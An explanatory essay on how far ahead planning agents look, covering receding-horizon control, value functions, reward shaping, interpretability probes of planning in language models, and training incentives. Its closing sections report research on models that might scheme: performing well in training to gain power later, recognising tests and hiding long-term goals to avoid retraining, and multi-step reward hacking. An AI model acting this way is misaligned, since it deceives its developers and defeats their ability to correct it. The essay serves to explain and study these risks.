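When the agent plans five steps ahead but replans after each step, the state settles at about 0.047. From there, it plans to hold the state at 0.047 for one step and then let it rise through 0.070, 0.129 and 0.251 to 0.5, because pushing less saves effort and the state is still well below the limit. It executes the first step, finds the state still at 0.047, and makes the same plan again. This takes 0.0022 units of effort per step. If the agent instead executes all five steps before replanning, the state moves back and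 forth between 0.18 and 0.5, and the effort is 0.14 per step, about 64 times as much. If the agent that replans every step looks ten steps ahead instead of five, the state settles at about 0.0015.

Schwenkel, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Economic Model Predictive Control without Terminal Conditions*, say that engineers often leave out terminal values and constraints because they are hard to design, and that Grüne's result helps to explain why this tends to work. They extend the guarantee to systems with bounded disturbances. Sun and Cantoni (2023), in *On receding-horizon approximation in time-varying optimal control*, consider linear systems with quadratic costs that change over time, where the agent knows the changes only as far as its horizon. With a suitable terminal value, they calculate how long the horizon must be to keep the loss over an infinite future below a chosen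 limit.

### When a longer horizon doesn't help

Grüne's guarantee compares the agent with the best steady state. In some systems, though, the best behaviour is a repeating cycle, and an agent that replans after every step can fail no matter how far it looks ahead. Müller and Grüne (2016) found a counterexample in *Economic model predictive control without terminal constraints for optimal periodic behavior*, and Schwenkel, Hadorn and colleagues (2022) work through it with specific numbers in *Linearly discounted economic MPC without terminal conditions for periodic optimal operation*.

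The agent starts in a waiting room. Waiting costs 1 per step, and so does moving to place A. From A it must move to place B at no cost, then return to A at a cost of 1.5. Going back and forth costs 0.75 per step on average, so the agent should leave the waiting room at once.

With N = 3, leaving at once costs 1 + 0 + 1.5 = 2.5. Waiting one step and then leaving costs 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, because the plan then ends just after the free move. So the agent waits. It faces the same choice on every later cycle, so it never leaves, although it always plans to leave one step later. With N = 101, the total is 76 for leaving at once and 75.5 for waiting one step, so it still waits. The difference is 0.5 for every odd N from 3 upwards, and in all these cases the agent stays in the waiting room at an average cost of 1 per step. For every even N, it leaves at once.

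Committing for longer solves the problem. An agent that executes two steps of its plan waits once, moves to A, and is then in the cycle. In general, according to *Dissipativity in economic model predictive control* (2019), convergence to the best cycle is guaranteed only if the agent executes a whole period of the cycle before replanning, so the designer has to know how long the period is.

Schwenkel and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require this knowledge. They multiply the cost at step k of the plan, counting from zero, by (N − k)/N, so later steps count for less. With N = 3, leaving at once costs 1.5 and waiting first costs 1.67, so the agent leaves at once. They prove that under this weighting the long-run average cost approaches the best possible as N grows. The more common exponential discount would not work here, because it shrinks so fast that even staying in the best cycle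 forever might not make up for the cost of getting there.

Grüne's guarantee can also fail when the agent's state has no limits. In *Stabilization of strictly pre-dissipative nonlinear receding horizon control by terminal costs*, Grüne and Zanon (2026) return to the doubling system but remove the limits on x. Doing nothing then has zero cost over any horizon, so the agent does nothing and the state keeps doubling. The average cost is zero, the same as at the best steady state, but the system moves ever further from that state. Limits on x would bound the state, although in their simulations with N = 5, it settled further from zero when the limits were wider.

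They show that a terminal cost that grows fast enough with distance can have the same effect without limits on x. If the terminal cost is x², where x is the state at the end of the plan, looking two steps ahead is enough to bring the state a third closer to zero on every cycle.

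## Can an agent that looks one step ahead pursue a distant goal?

It can, if its objective already accounts for the distant goal. The agents in the earlier examples found later rewards by searching ahead to the steps that earned them. A designer can instead work out the later consequences in advance and build them into the terminal value or the reward. An agent that compares only its next possible steps can then follow a plan of any length.

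### One-step lookahead with a value function

When a task has no end date, the sum of future rewards may be infinite. Researchers usually avoid this with a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. If γ is 0.9 and each step is a day, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 when it is one day away and 0.81 when it is two days away. An income of 1 a day forever, starting today, is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

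Let V(x) be the largest discounted total that an agent can obtain from state x. Bellman's equation for an unlimited future is

$$V(x)=\max_{u}\,\{\,r(x,u)+\gamma\,V(f(x,u))\,\}$$

where r is the reward for a step and f gives the next state. Unlike in the version for N steps, the same function stands on both sides, because an unlimited future is still unlimited a step later.

Suppose an agent has N = 1 and uses V as its terminal value. At each state, it picks the step that maximises the right-hand side, so its next reward plus the discounted value of the next state equals V at the current state. After k steps, the discounted rewards collected so far plus γᵏ times the value of the current state therefore equal V at the starting state. If rewards are bounded, the second term shrinks to zero as k grows, so the agent's total discounted reward is V at the starting state, which is the most that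 any agent could obtain.

In the shop from the earlier example, reordering earns 1 a day and having all three contracts earns 5. With γ = 0.9, having three contracts is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50. With two contracts, the best step is to sign the third, which earns nothing today and leads to a state worth 50 tomorrow, so V is 0.9 × 50 = 45. Working back in the same way gives the other values.

| Contracts signed | Value V | Score for signing | Score for reordering |
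|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.45 | 36.45 | 33.8 |
| 1 | 40.5 | 40.5 | 37.45 |
| 2 | 45 | 45 | 41.5 |
| 3 | 50 | | |

An assistant that looks one day ahead therefore signs on each of the first three days. Without the terminal value, it would reorder, as before, even though N and m are 1 in both cases.

The terminal value doesn't have to be exact. The agent chooses to sign whenever one more contract raises the terminal value by more than 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The true values rise by at least 4.05 per contract, so even a poor estimate could lead to the right choice.

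Somebody still has to calculate V. One standard method, *value iteration*, starts by giving every state a value of zero. It then applies Bellman's equation to all the states again and again, each time using the values from the previous round. In the shop this gives:

| Round | 0 contracts | 1 contract | 2 contracts | 3 contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
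| 3 | 2.71 | 4.05 | 8.55 | 13.55 |
| 4 | 3.65 | 7.70 | 12.20 | 17.20 |
| Limit | 36.45 | 40.5 | 45 | 50 |

The income of 5 a day at first affects only the value of the state that earns it, and each further round extends the effect to the state with one fewer contract. With the values from round 2, a one-step assistant with no contracts scores signing at 1.71 and reordering at 2.71, so it reorders. With the values from round 3, it scores signing at 3.65 and reordering at 3.44, so it signs. The assistant's one-step comparison is equivalent to a fourth round, and four days was also the shortest horizon at which it signed without a terminal value.

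Westenbroek, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2022) state in *On the Computational Consequences of Cost Function Design in Nonlinear Optimal Control* that the controller produced by k steps of value iteration is identical to a receding-horizon controller that looks k intervals ahead and replans after each one. The one-step agent needs little search because an earlier calculation already accounted for the later steps.

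### Putting the future into the reward

Learning by reward can be very slow when rewards are rare, so designers often add bonuses for progress. A badly chosen bonus can change which behaviour is best. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to avoid this with *potential-based reward shaping*. The designer picks a potential function Φ, which UQ Pressbooks' textbook describes as a heuristic measure of the value of each state. Moving from state x to state x′ then earns the usual reward plus

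$$F(x,x')=\gamma\,\Phi(x')-\Phi(x)$$

A *policy* is a rule that assigns a step to each state. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022), Ng and his co-authors proved that this kind of shaping never changes which policies are optimal.

The bonuses preserve it because they nearly all cancel. Each one adds the potential of the state the agent enters and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves. Over N steps, the discounted bonuses sum to

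$$\gamma^{N}\,\Phi(x_N)-\Phi(x_0)$$

Over an unlimited future, the first term goes to zero as long as the potentials are bounded. The second term depends only on the starting state, so it changes every policy's total by the same amount and does not change their ranking.

Over a short horizon, the first term remains and has the form of a discounted terminal value. An agent that sums N shaped rewards therefore makes the same choices as one that sums N ordinary rewards and uses Φ as its terminal value. If N is 1 and Φ is the value function V, the agent counts only the immediate shaped reward and still behaves optimally.

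In the shop, signing the first contract now earns 0 + 0.9 × 40.5 − 36.45 = 0, while reordering earns 1 + 0.9 × 36.45 − 36.45 = −2.645. The assistant signs, although its optimisation is myopic in the strict sense. With this potential, the best step always earns zero, and any other step earns minus the future reward it gives up.

*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts that Ng and his co-authors suggested using the optimal value function as a potential. It points out that this is circular when there is only one task to learn, because the designer would need the solution in order to help the agent find it.

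A rough potential is often enough, but it can also make a myopic agent choose badly. Suppose the designer sets Φ to 2 points per signed contract. A myopic assistant with no contracts then earns 1.8 for signing and 1 for reordering, and it goes on to sign all three. If the contracts are in fact worthless, so that the shop earns only 1 a day after signing them, the myopic assistant still signs, because its rewards on those three days are unchanged. An assistant that counts the whole future receives the same shaped rewards but reorders for ever, because the bonuses cancel over that horizon. The guarantee that shaping doesn't change the best policy therefore holds only for agents that look far enough ahead.

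Ordinary choices about a cost function can also change how far ahead an agent needs to look. Westenbroek and colleagues studied controllers that minimise the size of certain outputs, which the designer wants at zero, plus a weight ε times the control effort. If the rest of the system settles by itself once the outputs are at zero, then under the paper's assumptions the designer can make the necessary horizon as short as desired by making ε small enough.

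In other systems, holding the outputs at zero lets another part of the state become unstable. A bicycle illustrates the difficulty, because the rider has to steer slightly left before turning right. For these systems, the necessary horizon grows without limit as ε shrinks, and for some of them no choice of ε brings it below a certain minimum. Westenbroek and colleagues saw the same division between the two kinds of system in simulations with reinforcement learning.

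### How much lookahead do common problems need?

An exact value function is rarely available, so how much an agent needs to search depends on how well an approximate one works. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, tested a very rough one, the reward an agent can expect if it acts at random.

"Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon" analyses 155 environments with no chance events: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from a collection of computer-generated games called Procgen, and 33 small grid worlds. Episodes lasted between 10 and 200 steps. A program listed every state and transition in each environment, so the best behaviour could be calculated exactly. In 104 of the environments, an agent plays optimally if it always takes the step that would earn the most on average if all its later steps were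 random.

The shop belongs with those 104. An assistant could toss a coin each day to decide between signing a contract and reordering. Its expected totals starting with 0, 1, 2 and 3 contracts would be 29.6, 35.1, 41.8 and 50. A one-step assistant that uses these totals as its terminal value scores signing the first contract at 31.6 and reordering at 27.7, so it signs. The totals include a lot of the later income because the coin-tossing assistant usually signs all three contracts within about a week.

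Laidlaw and colleagues built their measure on a simple planning procedure. The agent tries every possible sequence of k steps, follows each with m random continuations to the end of the episode, and averages the total rewards. It keeps the first step of the best sequence and repeats the procedure from the next state. For each k, let m_k be the smallest number of continuations that gives at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. With A possible actions at each step, the *effective horizon* is

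$$H=\min_{k}\,\bigl(k+\log_A m_k\bigr)$$

If an episode lasts T steps, the procedure needs T²Aᴴ steps of experience. For any learning method, the worst-case exponent is about T instead of H. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game *Freeway*, H is at most 10.2, and searching one step deep is enough. The worst-case formula gives about 10²⁵ steps for that game, while the common learning algorithms PPO and DQN each solved it in under 1.5 million.

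The effective horizon H can be small even when every reward is far away. In one of the paper's examples, each correct step earns 1, but the agent receives the total only at the end of the episode. An agent that ignored everything beyond its search would have to search the entire episode. H is still as small as it would be if each reward came immediately, because the random continuations run to the end of the episode.

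The effective horizon also predicts how learning algorithms perform. PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of the 104 environments where the random-play rule works, and in 15 of the other 51. Across the environments that PPO solved, the correlation between the predicted and actual amounts of experience it needed was 0.81 for the effective horizon and 0.69 for an older measure that ignores rewards beyond a fixed window. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 31 with the effective horizon and about 110,000 with the older measure.

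The results were less clear in 77 versions of the grid worlds that the researchers shaped with potential-based bonuses. The effective horizon predicted the change in PPO's learning speed better than the window did, but for DQN the window correlated more strongly with the change (0.70 against 0.35).

Some problems require a full search. Laidlaw and colleagues construct one in which one first step earns a reward of ¾ immediately, while one exact sequence of T steps earns a reward of 1 at the end. Random continuations almost never complete that sequence, so the agent takes the ¾ unless it searches all T steps.

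Calculating H requires a complete table of the environment, which nobody has for most real tasks. The original study also left out chance. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, added randomness by making every environment repeat the agent's previous action 25 per cent of the time. In more than half of these versions, an agent that looked one step ahead and assumed random play afterwards still came within 5 per cent of the best return, with the lowest possible return counted as zero. A search of two to five steps was enough in many of the rest.

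### When the model or the value function is wrong

A longer search depends less on the terminal value and more on the model that predicts the results of each step. The one-dimensional example from the beginning shows how this affects the choice of horizon. Each step adds u to a state x and incurs a penalty of ½(x² + u²). Near zero, where the limit on u has no effect, the best step over an unlimited future is −0.618x and the exact terminal value is 0.809x².

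The table compares two faulty agents. The first has a correct model, but its terminal value, ½x², is too low. The second has the exact terminal value, but its model gives every move half its real effect. The entries show how far each agent's total cost over an unlimited future exceeds the minimum.

| Horizon N | Terminal value wrong, model right | Terminal value right, model wrong |
|---|---|---|
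| 1 | 3.0% | 0.35% |
| 2 | 0.06% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.001% | 3.0% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 4.5% |

The first agent should look as far ahead as it can, but the second does best looking only one step ahead, because each further step of search applies its wrong model again.

Shi, Tsiamis and De Schutter (2023) analysed this trade-off for linear systems of any dimension with quadratic costs in *Suboptimality analysis of receding horizon quadratic control with unknown linear systems*. If the model and the terminal value are both exact, the controller is optimal for every horizon N ≥ 1. If both contain errors, their upper bound on the loss suggests that in many cases the best horizon is either 1 or infinity, depending on which error is larger. Where infinity would be best, a moderate finite horizon comes close. The bound describes the worst case for errors of a given size, so an intermediate horizon might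 still be best for a particular system.

An agent that estimates its model from limited data has another reason to shorten its horizon. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) treat the problem with a long horizon as a form of overfitting, in which a method with too many options fits the accidents of its data. They distinguish the discount factor that defines good performance, γ_eval, from a possibly lower one, γ, that the agent plans with. For a given reward function, they count the policies that could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. With 10 states and 2 actions, there are 1,024 policies. If γ is zero and no state has tied rewards, only one of these can be optimal. If γ is close to 1, at least 256 can be, except when every state offers the same maximum reward.

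With n samples for each pair of state and action, they prove that the loss from planning with the estimated model is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

$$\frac{\gamma_{eval}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{eval})(1-\gamma)}R_{max}+\frac{2R_{max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, R_max is the largest reward, and |Π_γ| is the number of policies that could be optimal. The first term is the loss from planning with too low a discount factor, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γ_eval. The second is the loss from planning with a wrong model, which grows with γ and shrinks as data accumulate.

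Jiang and colleagues ran tests on small random environments with γ_eval at 0.99. As they raised γ, the actual loss fell and then rose. With more data, the loss was lowest at a higher γ.

A discount factor and a number of search steps are both called a "planning horizon", but they measure different things. Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, convert γ into a horizon of 1/(1−γ) and ask how high γ must be before raising it further stops changing the best policy. In the shop, signing is best whenever 5γ³ is greater than 1, so γ must exceed about 0.585, which gives a horizon of about 2.4 days. An assistant that searches without a terminal value needs four days because it ignores everything after its last day. The discounted assistant can have a shorter horizon because it still gives some weight to the days beyond it.

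Lefebvre and Durand find that a short horizon does little harm when an agent's actions hardly affect which states come next. An example is a recommendation system whose current suggestions don't influence the results of later ones. Lefebvre and Durand also cautiously suggest that their results support shorter horizons for agents that observe only part of the state.

Recent learned planners search only a few steps ahead. *HaM-World* (2026) compares several that control simulated bodies through a learned model of their environment. On four tasks, its own planner did best with horizons between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, its performance on three of the four tasks was 8.8 to 85.8 per cent lower than at its normal setting of 6. The standard version of TD-MPC2, an earlier planner, searches three steps ahead and scores the end point with a learned value function.

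An agent with a learned value function can still benefit from searching more than one step ahead. In a navigation task with obstacles, *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gave its planner a learned estimate of long-term reward at the end of the horizon. The planner did much better with a five-step horizon than with a one-step horizon, but nine steps brought no lasting improvement over five.

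A model's accuracy in predicting the next step may be a poor guide to how far ahead an agent should plan. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a world model on a navigation task, and the version with the lowest one-step error was the worst for planning towards distant goals. The versions also differed in how much past information they used, so the cause remains uncertain. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) instead uses the errors that build up over several steps to lengthen or shorten the search from state to state.

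DreamerV3, another system in the *HaM-World* comparison, follows a learned policy when it acts, without any search. During training, it improves that policy and a learned value function using imagined sequences, which are 15 steps long in the standard version. Its search horizon when acting is zero, but we can infer almost nothing from this about how distant the rewards that shaped its behaviour are. The same is true of any agent with a small N. Its horizon limits its foresight only if its reward, its terminal value, and any approval it is trained to win all leave out the distant future.

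## How far ahead do trained models plan when they produce one step at a time?

How far ahead a language model plans depends on what it has learned, not on a setting N. The model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, adds each token to the text so far, and computes again. If each token counts as a step, its commitment length is 1.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. As a transformer processes each token, it computes *hidden states*, long lists of numbers that it can use at every later token. A transformer can therefore keep a plan in its hidden states, whereas a receding-horizon controller discards the rest of its plan after each cycle.

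Researchers look for such plans in two main ways. They train a *probe*, a small separate model that tries to predict a later word from the hidden states at an earlier one. They also alter the hidden states and check whether the later text changes. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but only a successful alteration shows that the model uses it.

### Planning a rhyme

Rhymes are a convenient test of planning because the last word of a line has to match a sound that came well before it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

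To trace how the model did this, researchers approximated parts of its network with 30 million *features*, patterns of activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line, when "rabbit" was still seven words away.

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Suppressing both words and adding a feature for "green" worked only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. The earlier words in the line usually fitted the new ending. A poem about rain, for example, continued "And all the world is wet and green".

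They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, so either their method missed some or the model doesn't always plan. They also say the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that the cases they describe are successes.

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tried a simpler intervention on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference between the hidden states for two rhymes, such as "sick" and "pain", and added it at a single token at the end of the first line. All but the models worst at rhyming then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produce the correct one.

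Maar and colleagues also checked whether the words before the rhyme led up to it. They removed the last word of each couplet's second line and had the same model fill the gap without seeing the first line. All the models chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance. In a separate test with questions, steering a model towards a noun that begins with a consonant made it write "a" more often and "an" less often, before it reached the noun.

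*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared the information that probes can find in models with the information the models use. In rhyming verse, the probes predicted the rhyming word from the line break before it, which came eight tokens earlier on average. They did this far better than they predicted a word eight tokens ahead in ordinary text, where they did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

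They then replaced the hidden states at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched up to 63 per cent of the completions to the other rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect, although the probes had detected the rhyme there too. Replacing the hidden states at the last word of the first line did switch the rhyme in those models.

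Most of these models seem to look back at the word they have to rhyme with when they need the rhyme. Altering the hidden states at that word is therefore much like altering the prompt, so it is weak evidence of whether the model has already chosen an ending. The gap-filling test is better evidence of planning because it shows that the model writes towards the rhyme, regardless of where it stores the information, though it doesn't show that the model has already chosen a particular word.

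### Preparing for later tokens

Ordinary language-model training scores the prediction of each token separately, so it might seem to reward only work on the next token. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, explain why it can reward more than that. Write ℓⱼ for the expected penalty for a poor prediction at position j, and θᵢ for the network's parameters as it uses them at position i. Training adjusts the parameters according to the sum

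$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j$$

The terms with j = i improve the computation at each position for that position's prediction, and the terms with j > i improve it for later predictions, which use the model's earlier hidden states.

A model might therefore learn to compute something that is useless for the present token but useful later, which Wu and colleagues call *pre-caching*. Under their alternative, the *breadcrumbs* hypothesis, whatever helps with the present token also happens to help later. To distinguish between these explanations, they compared ordinary models with "myopic" ones trained without the gradient terms for later positions.

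The first test was an artificial task in which the model sometimes had to add up the values of a wavy function at ten earlier inputs. This is hard to do all at once but easy if the model has already calculated each value as its input arrived. In the version where the sum came up 30 per cent of the time, the ordinary model learned to prepare in this way and had an error of 0.003. The myopic model hardly learned the task. Its error was 1.03, compared with 1.26 for a model that always answers zero.

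The difference was much smaller for ordinary text. With the architecture of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the average penalty was 3.28 for the ordinary model, 3.40 for the myopic one and 5.33 for a model that could not use earlier tokens at all. The myopic model therefore kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of using earlier text, mostly from breadcrumbs. In another experiment, with models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching was more important in larger models.

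In this kind of training the text is fixed, so a model can prepare to predict a later word but can't change the text to make that word more predictable. Pre-caching therefore doesn't show that a model steers the text. In reinforcement learning on a model's own output, however, the tokens it writes affect what it writes next and what reward it receives.

### How the horizon varies with the task

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small models on several tasks and compared how far ahead the models' hidden states were informative. They compressed the hidden states into short codes and measured the *mutual information* between the prompt's code and the code for the model's state just before each later token. Mutual information is how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other.

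When the models completed sentences in an invented grammar, this quantity fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens. In a path-finding task, it stayed high over all the intermediate points on the route (two in the short version and four in the long one). In the short version, the model's hidden states before it answered held more information about the second intermediate point than the first, which may mean that it was working backwards from the goal.

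Each path-finding puzzle had two correct routes and a decoy. When a model trained in the ordinary way answered correctly, its hidden states held more information about the correct route it didn't take than about the decoy, 7.6 times as much in the short puzzles and 1.45 times as much in the long ones. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use these numbers only for comparisons within a task, so the numbers don't give a horizon to compare with a controller's N.

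Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In one task, the models went through a sequence one digit at a time to work out whether a given digit appeared an odd or even number of times. The researchers probed the models' hidden states for the final answer as they went. For a model the researchers had trained on these tasks, the probe gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.51 after the second-to-last digit, which is about chance, and 0.97 after the last.

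They also probed for upcoming tokens. For the next two tokens in the same model, the probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time, and accuracy generally declined beyond that. An early hint of the answer appeared on some easier questions, but it was less accurate than having the model answer without written reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models have a myopic planning horizon.

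That conclusion is about how much of the future the model has already worked out, which is different from how much of the future it considers when choosing. Someone adding up a restaurant bill doesn't know the total until the last item, but they add each item because they want the total. Similarly, a model that can't do the whole count in its hidden states might still write each step because it leads to the answer.

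A model can also write out a plan and refer back to it at every later token, which lets it follow a much longer plan than its hidden states held at the start. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports a related effect in two models generating random samples. Their hidden states were much less informative about more distant tokens, but became more informative as each model's output accumulated. By then they explained nearly 80 per cent of the variance in future tokens for one model and close to all of it for the other.

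### A plan that lasts to the end of a game

The longest learned plan in these experiments comes from the puzzle game Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. A bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead is valuable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that played on an eight-by-eight grid with four boxes. It had learned from 250 million moves, chose one move at a time, and had no built-in search procedure or model of the game.

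For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either prediction could be "never" for the rest of the game. They did far better than probes given only the board. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though often with mistakes such as a missing step.

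The plans could therefore cover the rest of the puzzle, however many moves that took. The agent also revised its plans as it computed. In one example, it first planned a short route for a box, but that route was impossible, and the agent replaced it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues could steer the agent into forming and carrying out a different plan by altering the plan in its hidden states.

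Training rewarded this agent for solving whole puzzles, so it is unsurprising that it planned that far. It is harder to say what happens when training rewards a model over one period but the model could also affect what happens after that period.

### How far ahead does training reward an agent for planning?

Developers often divide training into *episodes*, such as single games or conversations. In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of the word. The *intuitive episode* is the natural unit the designer picks, and the *incentivised episode* is the period over which training directly pressures the model to optimise. The two may have different lengths, because a training method can reward a model for sacrificing one game to do better in the next.

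Suppose the shop assistant trains on simulated runs of ten days, so the intuitive episode is ten days. If every run starts afresh, nothing the assistant does in one run can affect its score in a later one. But if each run begins with the stock left over from the last, the assistant could do better in the next run by ending the current one with more stock. Whether training rewards this depends on the training method.

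In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), David Krueger and colleagues set learners' discount factor to zero, so that the learners were supposed to count only immediate reward, and tested whether they would still act to improve later rewards. The learners faced a repeated choice modelled on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Here the other player was in effect the learner's own future self. Defecting earned more immediately, while cooperating improved the next reward. The learners should always have defected, but some learned to cooperate.

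One cause was *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20 per cent with copies of learners from the best 20 per cent, then randomly changes the settings that control how each learner learns.

Suppose a learner can *take*, which earns 1 now, or *invest*, which earns nothing now but adds 3 to its next reward. A learner that counts only immediate reward should take. But over an interval of ten steps, always taking earns 10 and always investing earns 27. The procedure therefore copies the learner that always invests, even though each learner's own training pushes it towards taking.

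Q-learning, a common method that estimates how good each action is, also led to cooperation in some runs. The same example suggests how. Investing repeatedly earns 3 a step, and taking repeatedly earns 1. A learner that can't match rewards to the actions that produced them may therefore value investing at about 3 and taking at about 1. It then keeps investing, although taking would earn 1 more at any given step.

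In both cases, the learner benefited from results of its own earlier actions that its objective was meant to exclude. Cooperation disappeared when Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that they were no longer affected by the results of their own earlier actions.

Later work has found other ways in which training can influence computation beyond the unit it scores. In the language models that Wu and colleagues trained, penalties for later tokens shaped the computation at earlier ones, even though the objective scored each token separately. Carlsmith's point applies to both cases. To find the incentivised episode, one has to examine how the training method assigns credit as well as where the designer drew the episode's boundary.

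### Could a model care about what happens after the episode?

Even if we know how far ahead training rewards a model for looking, the model might come to care about a longer period. Carlsmith describes two ways this could happen.

A model might acquire a long-term goal before it understands that it is in training. Goals don't have time limits by default. If a model earns reward by collecting gold coins, it may come to value gold coins whether or not it gets them before the episode ends. Training would correct this if the model gave up coins now to get more after the episode. If that choice never arises, training does not favor a goal limited to the episode over one with no time limit.

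Another possible reason to expect short-term goals is that developers can deliberately give a model the chance to sacrifice reward for later benefits, and penalise it if it does. Carlsmith expects this to work better before the model understands its training. After that, a model with a long-term goal might recognise the test and choose the short-term reward to avoid being changed.

Training might also create a long-term goal because such a goal leads to good scores. A model that understands its training and wants power later has a reason to perform well now. Carlsmith calls performing well for this reason *scheming*. One argument against training producing a schemer this way is that it changes a model in small steps, so small changes towards the long-term goal would have to improve the score as they occurred. If the model already tries hard to get reward within the episode, these changes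 might improve the score very little.

Carlsmith thinks that goals extending beyond the episode are more likely when developers want models to do long tasks. Developers might train on long episodes, which would give the model practice in planning over long periods. They might also use short episodes to train a model to work towards results far beyond them. For example, each episode could be one day's work on a factory, which an expert rates by how much it will help the factory succeed in ten years. The model could then earn a good rating by aiming at that distant result.

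The experiments on rhymes and puzzles don't measure how far into the future a model's goals extend. A model might plan only a few tokens ahead and still write every sentence to serve a goal that is years away.

### Testing an agent's horizon from its behaviour

One way to test an agent's horizon is to offer it a loss now in return for a gain later, and to increase the delay until it refuses. Suppose the shop assistant needs k contracts, instead of three, to raise its income from 1 to 5 a day. If it adds up income over N days with no terminal value, signing is better when

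$$5\,(N-k)>N,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad N>1.25\,k.$$

An assistant that would sign four contracts but not five therefore looks six days ahead.

The calculation works only if we already know how the assistant makes its decisions. An assistant that looks one day ahead might sign because it has a good value function, or because it copies shopkeepers who sign such contracts. An assistant with a long horizon might refuse because it expects the owner to stop it. A second test could help separate these cases. The tester announces that the contracts have become worthless and sees whether the assistant still signs them.

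| Assistant | Signs three useful contracts? | Signs them after the announcement? |
|---|---|---|
| Searches four days ahead | yes | no |
| Searches one day ahead, with stored values for each number of contracts | yes | yes, until it learns new values |
| Copies shopkeepers who sign | yes | yes |
| Searches three days ahead | no | no |
| Searches four days ahead, but expects the owner to refuse half the time | no | no |

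The second test distinguishes the assistant that searches four days ahead from the two that rely on stored values or habit. An assistant that can't plan far enough ahead to include the later income would still get the same result as one that includes it but treats it as uncertain. A tester could try to separate these two cases by guaranteeing the owner's approval and repeating the test, but this would work only if the assistant treated the guarantee as reliable.

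Even the second test is hard to interpret when the agent is a language model. A model can read the announcement and may have learned from its training text that people don't sign worthless contracts. It could then stop signing at once without working through the next four days. Unfamiliar tasks make a memorised answer less likely, but a model may fail them because they are too difficult.

Reaching a distant goal is also weak evidence of planning far ahead. The agent in the corridor walked 100 cells while looking only two steps ahead, because every step brought an immediate improvement. A useful test therefore needs a point where moving toward the goal makes things worse for a while, such as the heavy door.

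Goals that outlast the episode are also hard to test for, because the test has to offer a benefit after the episode ends and the model has to believe the benefit is real. A model with such a goal could also hide it if it recognised the test and expected its developers to retrain it for choosing the later benefit.

Two agents can also behave alike for different internal reasons, as Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B do when they complete a rhyming couplet.

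## Can training bound how far ahead an agent optimises?

Training can limit how far ahead it rewards an agent for looking, but it can't guarantee that the agent looks no further. The most developed method for setting such a limit is Google DeepMind's MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). It cuts the optimisation horizon used in training to one step and leaves the foresight to an approver.

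### Hacks that take more than one step

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way that the designer would not want if they understood it. A chatbot can do this in a single reply by flattering a user to get a good rating. MONA targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high total reward by following an undesired strategy over several steps, at least two of which are necessary for the high total.

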